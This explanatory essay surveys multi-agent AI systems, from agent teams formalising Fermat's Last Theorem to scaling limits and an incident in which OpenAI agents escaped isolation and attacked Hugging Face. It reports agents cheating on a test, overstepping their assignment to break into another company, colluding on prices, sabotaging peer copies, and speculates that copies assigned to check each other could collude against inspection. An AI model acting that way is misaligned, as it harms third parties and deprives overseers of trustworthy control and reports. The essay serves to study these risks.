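A group agent can hold views that most of its members reject. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose theory Genewein and colleagues draw on, study such cases. For example, three agents might run a company that launches a product only if it is safe and will sell.

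| | Is it safe? | Will it sell? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote directly on the launch, the company doesn't launch. If they vote on the two questions and the company acts on the answers, it launches a product that two of its three agents oppose. Someone who knew exactly what each agent would do alone still couldn't predict the company's decision without knowing its voting rule.

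AI groups could also be much more centralised than human ones. A human organisation needs layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others, whereas an AI chief executive could communicate directly with every employee. Genewein and colleagues think that human groups outperform individuals mainly because members work in parallel and specialists have different skills. Today's AI groups gain mostly from working in parallel. Their specialists are often the same general model with different instructions, and nobody yet knows whether such a group can become more intelligent than its members or only faster.

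### Proofs written by teams

The most impressive work by teams of agents so far is in checking mathematics. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long and leaves out steps that seem obvious to experts, but a computer needs every step to check a proof. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete proof of the theorem that a computer had checked. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, with one researcher occasionally telling them what to do next. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years. The agents produced 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and the finished proof used 29,500 intermediate theorems.

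Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which others. Agents could look up which statements were ready to prove, and many could work without editing the same files. The agents' ability as a group thus depended heavily on how they were organised, as well as on the model they ran on.

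A month later, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced the same kind of proof for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the human proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record and produced one new result in group theory. Teams of agents can also write ordinary software. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. It has 100,000 lines and cost about $20,000.

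These teams worked at superhuman speed, but the agents that checked Fermat's Last Theorem were following a proof that people had already found. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to do the same work, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. Nobody gave the whole job to one agent for comparison. If 50 agents had shared the work without waste, a single agent would have needed 550 days. It might have finished, or lost track as the early teams did.

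Proofs are also unusually easy to divide among agents. Once Lean has accepted a theorem, any agent can build on it without trusting whoever proved it. In most other work, such as planning a product or negotiating a contract, a colleague's mistake can go unnoticed until much later.

### A thousand agents and one theorem

Anthropic later repeated the Fermat proof with a much larger team. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. Anthropic made one agent the lead and the other 999 helpers, and gave them a shared database for claiming tasks and leaving notes. The new proof was a seventh as long as the original.

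The larger team was about 9 times as fast as the original one. It needed a third as many tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, and wrote them about 3 times as fast. If the original team had 50 agents, that threefold increase in writing speed came with 20 times as many agents.

The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the number of agents, because the second team also ran on a newer model and started with 60 statements outlining the route and 47 lemmas, or smaller results, that the first team had already proved. It does show that a thousand agents can work on one project for more than a day without the confusion that ruined Anthropic's first attempts with far fewer agents.

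### When more agents don't help

Even a perfectly organised team can't speed up work that has to happen in order. If a share $s$ of a project must be done step by step and the rest divides evenly among $n$ agents, the team is faster than one agent by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

| Share done in order | 50 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 times | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 34 times | 91 times |
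| 5% | 14 times | 20 times |

If 5% of the work has to be done one step after another, growing the team from 50 agents to 1,000 makes it only about a third faster. This estimate doesn't include the effort of coordinating. If every agent talks to every other, ten agents have 45 lines of communication and a thousand have 499,500, which is one reason to put a lead agent in charge.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from Fred Brooks's 1975 book, in which Brooks warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The paper cites several studies in which the gains from adding agents levelled off or reversed. The usual explanations are that agents duplicate each other's work, think too much alike and spend too much effort on coordination.

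*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison of single agents and teams. It covers 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every team got the same tools, instructions and total computing power as the single agent it competed with. When computing power isn't held equal, a team often wins simply by using more of it.

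| Task | Team structure | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | A lead agent coordinates | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Agents talk to each other directly | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All team structures | −39% to −70% |

These changes are relative, so a fall of 70% would take a single agent's score of 50 down to 15. Financial analysis divides into parts that agents can research separately. But in the planning game, each step depends on the one before, and agents on a team have to share what they know through messages that leave things out. Errors also multiplied 17-fold in teams whose members worked independently, compared with about 4-fold when a lead agent checked the work.

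Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent got more than 45% of a task right. This is limited evidence that teams will become less useful as models improve, because the researchers' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results, and their benchmarks consist of tasks that one agent can attempt alone. The Fermat proof, by contrast, took about six billion tokens, far more than one agent can keep in context.

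Other evidence counts against adding agents by default. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* says developers often use several agents where one would do better. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an Anthropic test in which coordinated swarms found about as many software vulnerabilities per token as agents working alone. The foundation thinks real attacks benefit more from coordination than that test suggests.

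An owner with spare chips may not care about results per token. If ten agents find the same number of faults per token as one, they still find them in a tenth of the time, which could decide a contest between an attacker and a defender. For superhuman ability, though, the most important case is a group that can do what no member could do in any amount of time. Experiments that compare groups and single agents on short tasks with equal computing power were not designed to detect such a group.

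### High prices without an agreement

Agents with different owners raise concerns beyond how well they work together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* summarises, sorts the possible failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate despite shared goals, like the early Fermat teams, who wanted the same proof and still couldn't work together. In conflict, agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate in ways that other people don't want, as when competing shops keep prices high.

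Sellers can collude without ever contacting each other, because a seller that expects retaliation for a price cut has a reason to keep its price up. Suppose two shops buy a product for $10 and 100 customers a day will pay up to $20, always choosing the cheaper shop. If both charge $20, they split the customers and each makes $500 a day. A shop that drops its price to $19 makes $900 that day, but if its rival responds and both end up charging $11, each makes only $50 a day from then on. Over ten days, keeping the price at $20 earns $5,000, while cutting it earns $1,350.

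Economists knew before chatbots that software could learn to collude on prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes how simple programs, learning by trial and error, came to set prices above the competitive level in simulated markets. Those programs needed long training in the particular market, which limited the practical danger. Hammond and colleagues also include a real-world case, the German retail petrol market.

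A language model can start setting prices as soon as it is given written instructions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports experiments in which agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers over many rounds. Their instructions were to earn as much as possible in the long run and did not mention colluding. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Incompetence is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4 had already been shown to find the most profitable price when it had the market to itself. Small changes to harmless-looking phrases in the instructions greatly affected how high the prices went. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they held off cutting prices partly to avoid a price war.

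The agents colluded against customers, which shows that separate owners and opposed interests are not enough to make agents compete hard. They exchanged no messages, so a regulator would have none to search for an agreement. Each agent served its own seller well, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would cooperate against the people they work for, which is the greater worry about superintelligence.

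It is harder to say how far the result extends. GPT-4 is several generations old, and sellers in a small simulated market can easily see who cut the price. Real markets have new competitors, changing costs and customers who don't always buy from the cheapest shop. More capable agents might find it easier to sustain high prices there, or they might get better at cheating each other unnoticed.

### Copies with different orders

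Agents that run on the same model don't automatically cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reported experiments in which groups of Claude agents failed to coordinate, colluded and sabotaged each other. According to Anthropic, current agents work well together when one treats another as a tool that takes a request and returns a result. They have more trouble working with long-lived equals that have their own goals, especially when nobody is clearly in charge.

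In an experiment modeled on something Anthropic had seen in real use, the company started three copies of one model and told each to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language, according to Anthropic's account, quoted on the link blog skybrian-links. The copies had four hours, and none knew at first that the others existed. Their conflicting goals led to sabotage, although the natural response to discovering the others would have been to stop and ask the person in charge which language to use.

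The result counts against the idea that all copies of a model form one system. These copies had the same training and presumably the same general character, but each followed its own assignment for the four hours. If rival states gave copies of one model opposed instructions, the copies might well fight. It is less clear whether they would keep fighting if the stakes were higher and they could negotiate, since the experiment was closer to a dispute over shared work than to a war between superintelligences.

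In another experiment, Anthropic tested whether a group of agents could combine what its members knew. Each agent held a piece of evidence for the right answer that no other agent had, while the information they all shared pointed to a wrong one. To succeed, agents had to bring up what only they knew and argue against the majority. Groups of people are known to be bad at this, and the agents failed in similar ways, but more capable models did better. This suggests that some of today's coordination failures will become less common as models improve.

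### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning.

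OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit known software faults. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken in the intended way. Agents given an impossible task began looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages where other agents would see them. On 8 July one agent posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

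The agents mainly wanted to find out how OpenAI would score them. Within hours, they had worked out what answer to submit for any task, but they believed an automated grader would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. They hoped private data at Hugging Face would reveal how this grader worked. The investigators understand that OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

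The agents organised themselves well. One with a large remaining budget took over the founder's notes and assigned work to hundreds of others, who often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also invented rules for putting tasks on hold and vetoing actions. But they sometimes interfered with each other or clashed openly. They began signing their messages after some agents impersonated others.

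Many agents took risks for the group. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but would give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and could put considerable pressure on them. The agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their assignment. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined anyway, because they thought the research would help everyone and were inclined to help their peers. At least one agent judged the plan malicious and refused to join.

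Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. This is some of the best evidence that a group of agents can do more than its members could alone, although it rests on judgement rather than a controlled comparison. The investigators had far too much material to read and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model made errors they caught only later, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it described, so it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated they were. Some of the agents in the attack were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

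It is also unclear how much of the cooperation arose spontaneously. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations, and they may have taken requests on the message board for legitimate instructions. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour.

### How one agent's idea becomes everyone's

The incident shows why testing agents one at a time can be misleading. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a forbidden message board. A developer who tested it a hundred times would probably never see this. With 1,200 agents running, there is a 70% chance that at least one will start a board, and with 20,000 it is practically certain. If most of the others join whatever board they find, a single unusual agent can determine how the whole group behaves.

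The developer would therefore need to measure both how often an agent starts something harmful and how readily others follow. The Cooperative AI Foundation finds that current evaluations mostly fail to measure the abilities or tendencies of agents in groups. Isolation is the obvious precaution, but it can fail, as it did with these agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate.

Having many agents didn't correct their mistaken belief about the grader either. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 make the same errors, the vote is still right only 60% of the time. The agents had based their belief on the same published description of the test, and they repeated that belief to each other for days. Adding agents increased the amount of work they could do, but apparently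 did little to improve their chance of noticing that the work was pointless.

### Whether copies count as one system

In July the agents behaved partly like many systems and partly like one. They had separate tasks and budgets, and they bargained, impersonated each other and quarrelled. But the decision that mattered most to outsiders was whether to attack, and nearly all the agents active at the time chose to do so. It therefore made little difference to Hugging Face that the attackers were not a single system.

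The agents could have agreed for several reasons. About 95% of those involved were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, so they had the same dispositions. They also had the same kind of task and read the same messages. In Anthropic's rewriting experiment the copies were at least as similar, but their orders conflicted, and they sabotaged each other. The two cases suggest that copies act together when their tasks give them a common aim, and that a shared origin alone doesn't give them a common aim. This conclusion is tentative because one case was a laboratory exercise with three agents and the other was an uncontrolled accident.

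If it is right, copies assigned to check each other could collude even while competing for the same reward, as long as both prefer that people not inspect their work. The pricing agents did something similar when they competed for customers but kept prices high. A developer could try to reward one agent for exposing another, but that works only if someone can tell whether a report is true.

None of these cases tested full rivals, meaning systems built by different companies with different training and different owners. The other 5% of the agents in the July attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also comes from OpenAI. Their participation shows that different models can cooperate, but two models from one company are not a strong test of whether rivals would. Kim and colleagues did use models from three companies, but they measured how well teams perform rather than whether the models would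 turn against their owners.

Superhuman systems might also behave differently because they would be more capable. Greater ability seems to help agents coordinate, both in Anthropic's test of combining evidence and in the second Fermat proof, where a newer model succeeded without the platform that the first team had needed. The quarrels and confusion among today's agents are therefore weak evidence that superhuman systems would be too disorganised to act together. It is harder to predict from their ability whether they would behave well. A more capable system might have realised that the grader didn't exist, so it had no reason to attack anyone, or it might have attacked in a way that was harder to detect.

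The stakes in most experiments were also low. A pricing agent loses nothing when the simulated market closes, and a copy that fails to rewrite a server in its assigned language suffers no lasting harm. A superhuman system that expected to be shut down, or that controlled a state's defences, would have far more reason to look for allies or to strike first. The July incident is more informative here because the target was real and the agents evidently wanted what they were pursuing, although that was only a good score on a test.

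The attack slowed early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. An external process had probably ended them. Hugging Face, a company separate from OpenAI, stopped the attack the next day by locking out the remaining agents.
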